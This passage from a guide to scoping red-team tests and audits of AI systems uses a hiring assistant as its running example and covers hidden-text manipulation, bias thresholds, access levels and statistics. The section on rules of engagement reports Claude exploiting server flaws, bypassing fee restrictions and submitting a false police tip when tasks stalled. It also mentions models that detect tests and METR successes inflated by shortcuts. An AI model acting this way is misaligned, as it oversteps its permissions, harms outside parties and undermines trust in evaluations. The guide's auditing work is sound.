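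The scope should state what each adversary knows and how often they can try. An applicant who copies a trick from an online forum gets one attempt per job. A CV-writing service that submits hundreds of applications can compare the results and improve. A recruiter who wants to help a friend may be able to see the scores. These people need different tests, and a red team that spends three weeks imitating the applicant learns little about the CV service. Stelling and colleagues found that five of the twelve developers showed no awareness that testers' efforts should match what real attackers could do. The employer may reasonably leave out some adversaries, such as a foreign intelligence service, as long as it records the decision.

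### Asking a question that has an answer

Two competent auditors could answer the question "Is the hiring assistant biased?" differently and both be right. One might compare average scores and find no difference, while the other might compare invitations to interview and find a large one.

A better question is whether the ranking breaks a particular discrimination rule, such as the *four-fifths rule*, the 0.8 threshold that US agencies use for comparing selection rates. The auditor can then ask, "Among people who applied in 2026, did women reach the top tenth at 80% or more of the men's rate?" This question specifies the groups, the outcome, the period and the pass mark, so the employer knows which records to hand over, and a second auditor with the same records should get the same answer. In the example above the answer is no, because the women's rate was 60% of the men's.

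A failure would give the employer's lawyers a specific result to examine. It would not prove that the employer broke the law, because an employer can sometimes justify a difference by showing that the selection method is related to the job.

The choice of outcome matters as much as the choice of rule. New York's median comparison for tools that give scores would miss the gap in the example, because half the men and half the women score above the median. That gives a ratio of 1.0, but the ratio is 0.6 at the cut-off recruiters use. An employer could publish the 1.0 in good faith without ever learning about the 0.6.

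Audits with vague criteria can become rubber stamps. Raji and colleagues warn that this can happen with audits of companies' environmental, social and governance records, which cover everything from global warming to executive pay and leave it unclear what the auditor is checking. Precise criteria can also mislead, because a narrow success can distract from everything outside it. Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy across all demographic groups while it faced legal action in several places over how it had collected people's faces.

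An audit should ask several precise questions, drawn from different kinds of criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors check a developer's claims and also judge its systems and practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. For the hiring assistant, auditors could check whether the product ignores hidden text as the vendor claims, whether the employer follows its policy on monthly reviews, and whether the system's use complies with discrimination law.

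### When to test, and when to test again

The best time for a first test is before the employer signs the contract, when it can still demand changes or decline to sign. The employer could have the assistant rank last year's applications and compare its rankings with the recruiters' decisions. Red-teaming that starts in the week before launch will usually come too late to change much.

*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as companies adjust the model and the software around it and users change their habits. It proposes that each conclusion state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when any of them is no longer met. An audit of the hiring assistant might hold only for one version of the model, for applications in English, and while recruiters read the top tenth of them.

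A company can schedule new tests by the calendar, by events or by both. Of the developers in the comparison by Stelling and colleagues, Microsoft promised to test its models again at least every six months. Naver, a South Korean company, promised to do so every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less on committing to any regular schedule. An ordinary company has little use for measures of a model's overall performance, but the combination makes sense there too. Some changes are too important to wait for the next yearly test, and a fixed date catches the changes that nobody noticed. For the hiring assistant, the list of events might look like this:

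| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the language model or changes its instructions | Everything, since the ranking may now work differently |
| Recruiters start reading more or less of the list | Selection rates for each group, which need only the existing scores |
| The employer uses the assistant for a new kind of job, country or language | Accuracy and selection rates for those applications |
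| An applicant complains, or someone publishes a new trick | The reported case and close variations on it |
| The vendor fixes a finding | The original cases and new ones of the same kind |
| A year passes without any of these | Everything, including whether the scope is still right |

The first event is the most important and the hardest to detect, because the vendor may not tell the employer about a new model unless the contract requires it. The employer can check for one by having the assistant rank the same 200 invented CVs every week. Language models give slightly different answers each time, so the employer should first measure how much the ranking normally varies. A larger shift would suggest that someone has changed the product.

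### What happens when the audited company sets the scope

A company that chooses the scope of its own audit can get a favourable result without hiding or falsifying anything. In January 2021, for example, the hiring-software company HireVue publicised the result of an audit by ORCAA as good news about its assessments. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, read the report and objected that the auditors had looked at only one use, ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. They had not examined the facial analysis that had drawn much of the criticism. Raji and colleagues cite HireVue among the companies that critics accused of concentrating on fairness and drawing attention away from harder questions, such as privacy and whether the product measures what it claims to.

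Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, handled its audit better, but the scope still left a large gap. Its software recommended candidates based on how they played a set of computer games. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers from Northeastern University examined the source code and data to see whether the company's checks enforced the four-fifths rule. The question was precise, and the public could read how the researchers had answered it. But software can satisfy the four-fifths rule while choosing candidates almost at random, so an employer also needs to know whether people who do well at the games do well at the job.

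The company being audited needs some say in the scope because it knows the system, it pays for the work, and no auditor can examine everything. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes letting auditors define their own measures and criteria, and widen the scope if they find something unexpected. A vendor of hiring software might resist such an open-ended agreement because of the cost. A cheaper protection is for the auditor to list in the report anything it asked to examine and the company refused. Readers of the HireVue announcement would then have known how much the favorable findings covered.

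### Checking the procedure or checking the result

A company can also narrow an audit by having the auditor check only whether staff followed a procedure, not whether the procedure works. For the employer's monthly review of low-ranked applications, twelve signed forms would be enough to show that staff followed the procedure. Testing whether the review works might involve adding some strong applications to the pile and seeing whether the reviewer notices them.

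The comparison by Stelling and colleagues shows how common the first kind is among AI developers. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored highest for outside audits because it promised a yearly audit of its compliance with its framework. Anthropic promised a review about once a year but restricted it to procedure. OpenAI promised outside tests of its security and safeguards but no audit of whether it follows its framework. None of the twelve developers promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. Seven scored zero on internal audit. (The paper gives the number as nine in one place, but names only seven and describes some form of internal review at the other five.) The scores measure public promises, and actual practice may be better or worse.

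Some of these promises have since changed. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. Six months later, it said only that it might show such teams unredacted versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the change.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July still limits the yearly review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". But the policy now also provides for outside experts to examine the risk reports that the company publishes every three to six months. These experts are to judge the reasoning, the overall level of risk and the redactions. They may publish their criticisms as long as they leave out confidential information.

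This second review is compulsory only when the report covers a model that can replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI research, and is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version cannot judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is that capable, so it keeps much of the control over the scope. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, now provides one check on this control. According to Anthropic's change log, the Trust has been able to request a review itself since April 2026 and must approve the reviewers.

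Few employers will write a framework for catastrophic risks, but many will sign an audit contract. They can check whether the contract restricts the audit to procedures, because such an audit has the same limits as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

### How companies in Singapore chose what to test

The Global AI Assurance Pilot gives some idea of how ordinary deployers settle these questions. The AI Verify Foundation and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched it in February 2025, pairing 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 firms that specialise in testing it. Each pair had to agree on what was worth testing, combining the deployer's knowledge of its work and customers with the tester's knowledge of methods.

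The organisers' main advice afterwards was to decide which risks matter based on the context. A general benchmark for offensive language, for example, would reveal little about the hiring assistant, which writes no messages to applicants. They also recommended checking an AI application's intermediate steps as well as its final output. For the hiring assistant, that would mean checking the PDF converter's text output, where a missing column is easy to see. In the final ranking, the error would look like an ordinary low score.

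These lessons are more relevant to an employer than anything from the leading AI developers, because the participants were using existing models for particular jobs. But the lessons come only from volunteers. The pilot didn't compare them with companies that chose their tests differently, so it can't show that this approach finds more problems.

### Rules of engagement

Red-teamers deliberately make systems misbehave, so they need written limits, which security testers call *rules of engagement*. The rules first list the permitted targets. The employer can allow attacks on its own account, but not on the servers of the vendor and the model's developer, which the applications also pass through. In many countries, breaking into a computer without the owner's consent is a crime, so the testers need written permission from each company whose systems they will attack, preferably for a separate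 copy of the assistant that ranks no real applicants.

The rules should also protect personal data. Invented CVs are safest, and they are enough for most attacks. If the testers need real ones, the rules should state who may see them, where they are kept and when the testers will delete them.

A stopping rule defines when the testers stop, for instance if they come across real people's data or if a test changes a real applicant's place in the list. The testers also need the names and phone numbers of people at the employer and the vendor who can shut the system down, including at night if tests run then.

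Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) shows what can happen when such limits are missing or unclear. On 9 October the company reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US federal, state and local government agencies. Claude had exploited software flaws to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its own tools. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

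Most of these incidents occurred during harmless tasks. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (Park, 2026), a detailed summary in Korean, lists web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms among them. In most of the reported incidents, Claude could not finish the task as instructed and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. In one test, Claude needed a tool on a university's server for a scientific analysis, but the tool returned an error. Claude extracted code from the server and then used a flaw in the software to run its calculation there.

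The best-known case began on 18 July, when Anthropic had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a made-up tip. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter caught the tip before any detective saw it. According to CBS News, Anthropic told the police on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later. The police called the delay unacceptable.

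This test placed almost no restrictions on targets, since any page on the web could come up. A rule against submitting forms on real sites would have prevented the tip, as would using copied pages with no connection to the internet. A stopping rule would have helped only if a person or program had been monitoring the test. Anthropic found most of the cases by reading back through records from July onwards.

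Developers have reasons for testing on the live internet. Park explains that some tasks, such as searching for obscure facts, are hard to imitate offline, and that companies must run public benchmarks the same way to compare scores. Anthropic runs each task hundreds or thousands of times, so even rare behaviour will sometimes occur. The company thinks that stating targets, permitted actions and network limits more clearly might have prevented some of the incidents. But people give AI systems vague instructions every day, so Anthropic also relies on training and automatic filters.

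Technical limits are more reliable than written ones, because a model can ignore an instruction but can't reach a network it isn't connected to. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has now cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a filter the company had already introduced to detect attempts to escape a test environment. The filter blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The UK's AI Security Institute is adding network controls and live monitoring to its own cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Even these limits can fail if someone sets them up wrongly. Park describes an earlier case in which an outside partner's configuration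 error let Claude reach the real internet during a cybersecurity test and break into the systems of three organisations.

How much of this applies to an employer depends on what its system can do. An assistant that only ranks CVs cannot submit a false tip to anyone. If it can also email candidates or book interviews, it could invite a stranger to a nonexistent interview or reject a real applicant during a careless test. The red team's own tools may pose a similar risk, since many testers now use AI agents to generate and carry out attacks. The employer should disconnect the test copy from its email and calendar, and require the testers to put similar limits on their agents.

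### A scope statement for the hiring assistant

The employer can put all of these decisions on one page, which the testers, the vendor and the manager responsible for the assistant sign before work begins. The employer would have to defend its choice of pass marks, and only the four-fifths rule has legal standing.

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| System | The hiring assistant, chosen first because its mistakes can cost people jobs and few applicants would notice them |
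| Boundary | From the web form to the interview invitation: PDF converter, vendor's instructions, language model, ranking, recruiters, monthly reviews |
| Question 1: discrimination | Among 2026 applicants, did every sex and ethnic group reach the top tenth at 80% or more of the highest group's rate? |
| Question 2: career gaps | In a list of 1,000, do CVs that differ only in a two-year gap land within ten places of each other? |
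| Question 3: manipulation | Can hidden text lift any of 50 weak CVs into the top tenth? One success is a failure of the test. |
| Question 4: human review | If testers add 20 strong applications to a copy of the monthly sample, does the reviewer pick out at least 16? |
| Adversaries | A single applicant with public tricks; a CV-writing service with 500 attempts |
| Unlisted problems | One day in five for anything else the testers find suspicious |
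| Dates | 11 to 29 January 2027; again after any event on the list of triggers, and within a year at the latest |
| Permitted targets | The vendor's test copy, with email and calendar disconnected; no attacks on the live system or on the developer's servers |
| Data | Invented CVs for attacks; real records for question 1 only, on the employer's computers, with the testers' working copies deleted by 31 March |
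| Stop if | Real applicants' data appear in the test copy, a test affects a real application, or the assistant contacts anyone outside |
| Emergency contacts | One named person each at the employer, the vendor and the testing firm, with telephone numbers |
| Left out | Whether high-ranked people do better at the job; age and disability, apart from career gaps; theft of applicants' data; dishonest recruiters; the inside of the language model |

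The omissions have different causes. The employer cannot inspect the language model and may have no reliable records of applicants' disabilities. Testing for data theft requires security specialists and a separate test. The most serious omission is whether highly ranked applicants become good employees, because the employer bought the assistant to find them. Checking this would require a year or more of performance records, and the employer would have to hire some low-ranked applicants for comparison. The manager who signs the page should give each omission an owner and a date, or record that the employer has decided to accept it.

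## Collecting evidence and judging what it shows

Once everyone has signed the scope statement, the testers can start collecting evidence. How much it proves depends on what they can see, how they run the tests and how many results they have. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking three questions about any result: what exactly is the claim, what did the testers test, and do the two match? Suppose the hiring vendor claims that its assistant treats all applicants fairly, and cites a test on 500 invented CVs for office jobs, all in English. Even if the test is flawless, it doesn't show how the assistant treats a driver who applies in Polish.

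### Testing from the outside

Testers have *black-box access* when they can give a system inputs and read its outputs but see nothing in between. This is enough to show that a failure exists, such as a hiring system ranking candidates lower because of a career gap. But testers will miss any problem that appears only with a kind of CV they never submitted.

Outside testers need information about the model and time to study it, as well as access to it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate requirements, and notes that two outside testers had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper covers tests for dangerous capabilities, but testers of a hiring assistant can face the same limits. If the vendor allows 100 submissions a day, a test with 3,000 CVs takes a month.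 Testers who don't know that the vendor's converter strips out hidden text may conclude that the language model resists it.

Outside testing has another weakness: some models can distinguish a test from real use. Apollo Research (2026) warns that such a model could behave more safely during the test than afterwards. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which Apollo made it appear to GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test. A hiring assistant has no obvious reason to rank CVs differently during a test, but testers can easily reduce the risk by making their invented CVs look real.

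### Seeing inside the system

*Grey-box access* gives testers a partial view of a model's internals, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word. *White-box access* gives them everything, including the weights, the model's internal calculations and the ability to retrain it. Apollo Research argues that white-box tests can reveal why a model behaves well, and so justify more confidence than outside tests, which show only the behaviour.

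For example, the hiring assistant might rank men and women equally in a test because the invented CVs differed only in first name, which the vendor's code deletes. From outside, the model would seem unbiased. A tester who could read the code would realise that the model never received the names, and would try CVs that mention a women's football team.

Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce false alarms as well as missed risks, partly because it lets testers measure small effects more precisely. For example, a career gap might lower any candidate's score by half a point out of 100. That rarely changes the rank of a candidate far ahead of the rest, but it can move one in the crowded middle down dozens of places. Testers who see the scores could detect the half-point drop in far fewer trials than testers who see only the ranking.

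Companies have reasons to refuse outside testers access, since testers could leak trade secrets and supervising them takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage both problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and a single contact person for the testers. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, a report from the US government agency NTIA, also describes a risk to the privacy of people whose data the testers see.

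An employer can reasonably ask the vendor for the assistant's scores, instructions and ranking code. The vendor can't provide the model's weights because it doesn't have them, and few auditors of hiring software would know how to use them.

The testers should also keep some information from the vendor. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends test environments where the audited company cannot watch or influence the tests. A vendor that could read the 50 weak CVs in the manipulation test might adjust its product to handle those 50.

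### Reading records and interviewing staff

Auditors cannot answer some questions by examining the software alone. For example, they need the employer's records and staff to find out who approved a change to the cut-off. The records also show what happened to real applicants, which tests on invented CVs cannot show.

But records are often poor. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) explain in *Can AI be Auditable?* that many developers regard documentation as optional and time-consuming, especially when they work on several projects at once. If nobody recorded where the training data came from or who labelled it, an auditor cannot properly check the data for bias. The auditor should then report that the question remains open, since a missing record doesn't prove that the assistant is biased. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors count an unjustified refusal of access against the company,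 as financial auditors do.

Interviews can reveal how practice differs from policy. For example, a recruiter might mention that in busy weeks the team reads only the first hundred applications. The auditor should check this against the hiring software's log of which applications the team opened, since people forget, guess and protect their colleagues. If the log covers only the past month, the auditor could at least ask two recruiters separately.

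Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only an AI developer's finished model cannot see many of the risks, because these depend on the procedures and controls around the model. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It has an interest in that conclusion because it is preparing to do such work itself, but the argument is sound. An employer can act on it more easily than a developer can, because its hiring records contain fewer secrets that a competitor could use.

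### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion with very different degrees of confidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four *AI Assurance Levels* to tell readers how much confidence an audit of a leading AI developer justifies. At each higher level the auditors see more and take less on trust:

| Level | Time and access | What the auditors can detect | What they still take on trust |
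|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of a system, some internal documents, a few interviews | Dangers that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Most of what the company tells them, including that staff do what the documents describe |
| 2, moderate | Months or more; grey-box access, samples of logs, records of decisions, interviews across departments | Careless safety work; favourable test results that the company picked out; departures from policy in the areas examined | That the areas they sampled are typical, and that the company is not deceiving them |
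| 3, high | Several years; white-box access, continuous monitoring, the right to examine anything | Most concealment; large training runs that the company did not disclose | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, checks on the computing hardware, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to evade the checks or found a flaw in well-studied encryption methods |

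When the proposal appeared in January 2026, auditors had tried only the first level. The proposal describes the third and fourth as not yet feasible, but suggests they might become so in early and late 2027, respectively, if companies and governments invest soon. Its cost estimates, which it calls very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, about $1 million or more for level 2, and possibly several million dollars a year for levels 3 and 4.

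The levels are a reasoned proposal. Each higher level is expected to give more confidence, but nobody has tested this by having several teams audit the same company at different levels and comparing what they found.

Few employers would pay such prices to check a hiring assistant, and they don't need to look for secret training runs. But the last column of the table is useful for any audit. A three-week audit based on the web form and the vendor's policies resembles level 1, and its report should list what the auditors took on trust. The auditors can also cheaply copy two features of level 2 by repeating a sample of the vendor's own tests and checking that the version they tested is the one the recruiters use.

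### Designing a red-team exercise

Red-teaming the hiring assistant needs several kinds of tester. An experienced recruiter can tell whether a ranking makes sense. People the assistant might treat badly, such as applicants with disabilities or foreign qualifications, know of problems that a recruiter may never have encountered. Automated tools can run thousands of variations. These testers are most useful together. For example, a nurse who trained in Manila might notice that the assistant seems to ignore her degree, and a tool could then submit 500 pairs of CVs that differ only in the country of training to measure how often this happens.

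Large companies also look outside for people to test their systems. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, through which the company works with universities, researchers and regional experts. An employer could get some of the same benefit by paying a few recent applicants for a day's work.

Next, the testers need to know what kind of claim their results should support. OpenAI distinguishes tests of what a system can do at its best, tests of how well its safeguards withstand attack, and comparisons between systems. A comparison needs identical conditions for every system, while a test of safeguards needs the strongest attack a realistic adversary could carry out. The manipulation test for the hiring assistant is a test of safeguards. If the CV-writing service in the scope statement can make 500 attempts, a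 red team that stops after 50 may underestimate what the service could achieve.

Test results can depend heavily on how much text a model is allowed to process. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a tenfold increase in that limit improved a model's performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest limit tested, so the model's maximum may be higher than the tests showed.

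The testers should write down what counts as a failure before the first test, because afterwards it's tempting to explain away awkward results. The scope statement defines successful manipulation as lifting any of 50 weak CVs into the top tenth, but it doesn't say who decides which CVs are weak. Two recruiters who take no part in the attack could each decide this separately. The testers also have to decide how to count a test in which the assistant returns an error instead of a score. If their software counts errors as successful resistance, a product that crashes on every suspicious CV will get a perfect result, even if it also crashes on honest ones.

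A system can also pass a test for the wrong reason. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when those successes were excluded. In the hiring test, the assistant might rank all the weak CVs low because the testers wrote them on the same unusual template.

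OpenAI wrote this guidance for testing the most capable models, including its own, and asks evaluators to run at least one baseline test through Codex, an OpenAI product. Evaluators might prefer other tools, but the advice to describe the exact set-up and look for misleading passes makes sense for any system.

### Checking the graders

Testers often use another AI model to decide whether each trial was a failure, because people are slow and expensive. Both people and models make mistakes, and these matter most when real failures are rare.

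Suppose the testers run 1,000 trials, of which ten are real failures. The grader catches nine of the ten but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50. The report would then show 59 failures, of which only nine are real. A person should therefore check every flagged case, and also read a random sample of the cases the grader passed to estimate how many failures it misses.

Human graders also need checking. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a study of AI in university examinations, cites an experiment in which 28 people graded programming work using the same marking guide. Their agreement was close to zero, and individuals were inconsistent when they graded the same work again. A grader deciding whether the assistant's explanation of a low score is "discriminatory" could face the same difficulty, though checking whether a CV reached the top tenth probably takes less judgement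 than marking a student's program.

Consistency is easier to achieve than accuracy. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), researchers had an AI system grade 15 handwritten exam papers twice, a week apart, and it gave each paper the same grade both times. Its grades matched each other more closely than they matched the human grader's. A grader can make the same mistake every time, so testers need to compare its decisions with those of people who have studied the cases carefully.

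### Keeping a log

Another team should be able to repeat the exercise from its log. For each trial, the log should contain the exact CV, the job advert, the assistant's answer, the time, the version and settings of the product, and the grader's decision. It should also include failed attempts, because a success on the first try means something different from a success on the 400th.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) wanted to reanalyse published attacks on language models for their paper *Comparison requires valid measurement*, but the saved data were not detailed enough, so they had to run new experiments. They also found that published reports often left unclear how the researchers had calculated their success rates.

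A log is of limited use if the tested version no longer exists, so the employer could ask the vendor to keep the test copy unchanged for, say, six months. Since the log describes every trick that worked, only people who need it should have access.

### Right once or right every time

A single correct answer shows that a system can do a task, but an applicant needs it to work on the day they apply. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Humanity's First Exam*. The researchers, all at Google, wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each made up of an original and three close variations. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

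The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 85.8%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Smaller, faster models did much worse. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered 69% of the questions correctly on a single try but got only 19% of families entirely right. A vendor that processes 40,000 applications a year might well choose such a model to save money.

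Accuracy also depended on reasoning effort, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 getting 68% of families right at the highest setting but only 35% at low effort. A vendor could therefore make its product less reliable by lowering this setting, without changing the model.

These percentages don't predict mistakes in hiring, because the questions have little to do with CVs and the researchers kept only those that at least one model had got wrong during development. Individual volunteers working without tools answered 91% of the original questions correctly, so a fair comparison for the assistant would be a recruiter who also makes mistakes.

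The pattern of the mistakes is more useful to testers. GPT-6.2 Astra had a single-try accuracy of 97.8%. If its errors had been random, it would have given 16 correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time. It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it repeatedly got wrong. Among the 12 best models, most question families with any mistakes had them in only one of the four variations. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variation and rarely failed the other three. Testers who submit one CV a hundred times may therefore miss a failure that a slightly different CV would trigger at once.

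The right measure depends on whose chances the testers want to know. An honest applicant needs the assistant to work every time, whereas an attacker needs it to fail only once. Even if a trick works on only 1% of attempts, a CV-writing service that makes 500 independent attempts has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Why success rates are hard to compare

A manipulation success rate depends on how many times testers try each CV. Suppose one hiring vendor's testers try each test CV once and report that manipulation succeeded on 2% of them, while a competitor's testers try each one ten times, count any success, and report 8%. The competitor's product could still be more resistant, because a success rate of about 0.8% on each independent attempt would produce about 8% after ten.

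Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in published research. One study reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an older one. For each request, the researchers had used the most promising of 392 answers with the new method, but only one answer with the old. An attack that works one time in a hundred has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries, so the comparison could not show which method was better.

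Test cases can also differ in how clearly they break the rules being tested. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that another study had used to test whether models would break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Only one clearly broke the rules, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that answered all ten would have looked unsafe mainly because of the choice of requests.

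Graders' errors can also make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In an example from the same paper, attacks succeed against two systems exactly half the time, and the grader judges 80% of the results from each correctly. With one system it misses more of the real successes and reports a rate of 46%, while with the other it raises more false alarms and reports 60%. Testers therefore need to know how often the grader makes each kind of error on each system they compare, not just its overall accuracy.

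An employer choosing between two hiring assistants can avoid most of these problems by testing both itself, with the same CVs, the same number of attempts and the same definition of failure, instead of relying on percentages from sales brochures.

### What 300 trials without a failure prove

Suppose an auditor picks 300 of last year's 40,000 applications at random, compares each original file with the text the vendor's converter produced, and finds nothing missing. The converter may still damage some applications, because a random sample can miss them by chance.

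If the converter damaged 1% of all applications, the chance of picking 300 undamaged ones would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. At any higher rate, the chance would be smaller. The auditor can therefore report, with 95% confidence, that the converter damages no more than about 1%. Statisticians call the shortcut the *rule of three*: when a test finds no failures, three divided by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate.

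A perfect result in 300 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%, which for 40,000 applications a year means up to 400 people losing part of their CV. To lower the limit to 0.1%, or 40 people, the auditor would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. At three minutes per application, that would take 150 hours instead of 15.

The same caution applies to the perfect scores in *Humanity's First Exam*. Most of the 18 models could answer at least one question in each of the 136 families, but Kelly and colleagues report a margin of error that reaches down to 97.3%, because 136 families are too few to rule out an occasional failure.

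The calculation works only if the trials are independent and represent normal use. Thirty CVs converted ten times each make 300 trials, but if the converter treats the same file the same way every time, the auditor has effectively run only 30, and the limit is about 10%. A sample from a single week in March might contain no applications from school leavers, who apply in summer. The calculation also assumes that the auditor notices every failure. An auditor who overlooks a fifth of them has shown only that the rate is below about 1.25%, or 500 applications a year.

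Adversarial trials are neither independent nor typical of what applicants send, because red-teamers choose the attacks they expect to work and adapt each one to the results of the last. If 300 attacks fail, dividing three by 300 does not show that fewer than 1% of future attacks will succeed, since the next attacker may use a method the red team did not think of.

A failed attack is some evidence that a system is safe, especially if the testers were skilled and had plenty of time. A single successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but red-teaming is less good at measuring how common the weakness is. An employer that wants to know both needs to test a random sample of ordinary job applications as well as use a red team.

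### How sure an impact ratio can be

Chance also affects comparisons between groups. Suppose the auditor examines applications for one type of job, for which recruiters read more of the list than usual. Among the applicants, 300 of 1,000 men (30%) and 84 of 400 women (21%) ranked high enough for a recruiter to read their application. New York's bias audit requires an *impact ratio*, which here is the women's rate divided by the men's. It is 0.70, below the four-fifths benchmark of 0.80.

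With a few more successful women or a few fewer successful men, the ratio would have been different. Auditors can estimate the size of this effect with a standard formula, which works on the natural logarithm of the ratio:

- The logarithm of 0.70 is −0.357.
- Its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is the square root of (1/84 − 1/400 + 1/300 − 1/1,000), or about 0.108.
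- Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range from −0.569 to −0.144.
- Converting these back from logarithms gives a 95% interval from about 0.57 to 0.87.

The interval includes 0.80, so the assistant could still meet the benchmark in the long run. But it doesn't include 1.0, the value for equal treatment, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap. This result doesn't justify the employer reporting that the assistant passed, or a critic reporting proof that its long-run ratio is below four-fifths.

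If these 1,400 people were all the applicants for the job in 2026, and the auditor asks whether women reached the recruiters at 80% of the men's rate that year, the answer is no. The interval doesn't affect that answer, because the auditor has counted everyone. It does matter if the employer wants to know how the assistant is likely to treat next year's applicants, or if the 1,400 are a sample from a larger group.

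If the two rates stayed the same, the auditor would need about two and a half times as many applicants, roughly 2,600 men and 1,040 women, to narrow the interval enough that its upper end fell below 0.80. The employer receives enough applications for that, but it may have to combine several types of job, and the combined ratio can hide a worse ratio for a single type.

The formula also accounts only for chance. If another 500 applicants left the question about their sex blank, the true ratio could be higher or lower, and a larger sample with the same gap in its records would not show which.

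## Securing the independence of testers and auditors

The auditor who found an impact ratio of 0.70 can truthfully write that "women reached the recruiters at 70% of the men's rate" among last year's applicants, or that "the data do not establish that the assistant misses the benchmark in the long run." The employer would much rather publish the second statement, so an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to lead with it. Assessors are independent to the extent that they have no such reason, or that somebody would notice if they acted on it.

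### Seven questions about an assessor

Knowing that an assessor comes from outside the company settles very little. Raji and colleagues argue that a third-party audit may work no differently from a first-party one if the audited company picks and pays the auditor, decides the scope and access, and has to do little about the results. An employer learns more by asking who selects the assessor, who pays, what else the assessor sells to the company, how long the relationship lasts, who controls scope and access, who may edit or block the report, and who receives it. For the hiring assistant, the usual answers would be roughly these:

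| Question | Internal red team | Internal audit | Hired consultancy | Unpaid outside researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the assessor? | A product or security manager | The board appoints the head | Often the department under review | The researcher |
| Who pays? | The employer, in salaries and bonuses | The employer, from a budget the board approves | The employer, by fee | A university, a grant or nobody |
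| What else does the assessor do for the company? | May help to build or repair the system | Little, apart from some advice | Perhaps legal, software or recruitment work | Usually nothing |
| How long does the relationship last? | As long as the job | As long as the job | One contract, with hope of renewal | One project |
| Who controls scope and access? | The team's managers | Internal audit, under a plan the board approves | Whoever writes the contract | The researcher sets the scope, but the company can refuse access |
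| Who may edit or block the report? | The team's managers | Nobody, though managers may comment | Whoever the contract names | Nobody, though lawyers may try |
| Who receives it? | The product team | The board and senior managers | The department that ordered it | The public |

An internal red team is often the most useful tester because its members know the system and can start immediately, but it is also the least independent. The manager who sets their bonuses may also have promised a launch date, and that pressure can influence what they report.

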